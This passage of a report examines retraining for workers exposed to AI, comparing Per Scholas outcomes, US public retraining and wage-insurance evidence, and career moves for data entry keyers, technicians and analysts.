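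The early results look good but are hard to interpret. Per Scholas' *AI is redefining entry-level tech roles* reports that more graduates found a first technology job in 2025 than in any earlier year, but that number would also rise if Per Scholas trained more people. Fortune reported in February 2026 that 80% of graduates find work within a year, so most of the graduates behind that figure must have finished before 2025. A new randomised trial under way outside New York could show whether the course still raises pay.

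### General programmes for displaced workers

Most public programmes do not target an industry or work closely with its employers, and their results are weaker. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed about 23 million periods of participation in the US public system that Hyman and colleagues also studied. After the programme, about 27% of people returned to their previous occupation and 45% to their previous industry.

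Jacobs and Canedy gave each person a score between −1 and 1. Half of the score depends on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involves less routine work, their measure of the risk from older kinds of automation. Someone whose pay and kind of job stay the same scores 0. The average was 0.05 and the median 0.01, and nearly all of the average came from pay. A high score does not mean a worker is safe from AI, since a keyer who became a programmer would probably score well even though programming is highly exposed to AI.

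These results do not contradict the $1,470 gain, because only about 5% of the people in the records received any training, and the others mostly got help finding a job. Older randomised trials are harder to reconcile with the gain. The trials found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, according to Jacobs and Canedy's review. Perhaps general training works only when employers are short of staff, as they were in the years with the largest gains. Or perhaps caseworkers chose the most promising people, and matching could not fully correct for that.

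The public system also gives people less support. About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers worth roughly $2,500 each ($500 million in total), less than a third of the cost per person at Per Scholas. They choose from more than 75,000 courses without data that would let them compare results. About 40% end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. Apprenticeships had the best outcomes in Jacobs and Canedy's data but made up only 2% of training. Employers choose their apprentices, so selection probably explains part of that success.

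Trade Adjustment Assistance is a separate US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Jacobs and Canedy write that many regard it as a failure, but that the effects of its retraining can take years to appear and many evaluations end too early to measure them. Newer evidence favours another part of the programme, wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference if they take a lower-paid job. It may help people return to work sooner and earn more in the long run. For a keyer close to retirement, wage insurance could be more useful than a course, because few working years remain in which to earn back the cost of the course, and older participants had less success in the public programmes.

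### Moves open to keyers, technicians and analysts

The exposure figures in this table are Anthropic's observed exposure scores. For comparison, data entry keyers score 67%, financial analysts 57% and market research analysts 65%.

| Move | Pay in the new job | Usual preparation | Exposure of the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyer to help-desk technician | $51,000–69,000 | 12 to 15 weeks and the A+ certificate | 47% |
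| Tier 1 technician to systems administrator | $62,944 on average in 2013–2015 | experience and further courses in networks and servers | 47% or less |
| Junior analyst to data scientist | roughly the technology average of $104,556 | usually a degree, with programming and statistics | 47% or less |

The keyer's move to the help desk is the best tested, since Per Scholas trained people for that job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects that occupation to shrink far more slowly than data entry. But NPower counts both data entry and the help desk among the most exposed jobs, so the keyer may have to change jobs again. Field service is less exposed because technicians have to replace broken parts on site, but it suits only people who can travel and do physical work.

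A tier 1 technician can build on their current job. Fortune describes Kenetra Woods, who took a 12-week A+ course at Per Scholas and later several others, and is now a systems administrator for the state of Indiana. She earns $28 an hour, about $58,000 a year for full-time work, up from at most $20 an hour in health care and inventory management. Her case does not show how many technicians make this move, and the Bureau expects the number of administrators to fall slightly too.

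The occupation a junior analyst would retrain for is growing fast, but the training is an obstacle. A 15-week course can't replace a degree in statistics, though an analyst who already has one may need only programming skills and practice. The pay figure is only a rough guide because it is an average for the whole technology industry.

Little evidence exists on how often people make these moves. The Burning Glass Institute (2026), a labour-market research group that worked with NPower, counted 57,844 past moves out of user support along common career paths, and 52,946 out of network and systems administration. Destinations for entry-level technology workers included systems analysis, network support and IT project management. These counts exclude people who stayed in the same job or left the field, so they do not measure a technician's chance of promotion.

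AI could also close some of the paths to better-paid jobs. More than 15 million US workers without a four-year degree are in jobs highly exposed to AI, according to *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 11 million of them are in jobs that have traditionally led to better-paid ones, and AI could affect almost half of those routes. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* gives a more hopeful picture for the workforce as a whole. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations whose workers are relatively well placed to change jobs, while 3.3 million are poorly placed to do so.

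No published study seems to have counted how many data entry keyers become technicians. The WorkAdvance control group provides a rough upper limit on the success rate of keyers who try without special help. Its members wanted an IT job enough to apply for training, had passed the screening, and could take other courses in the area. Two years later, 18% of them worked in IT.
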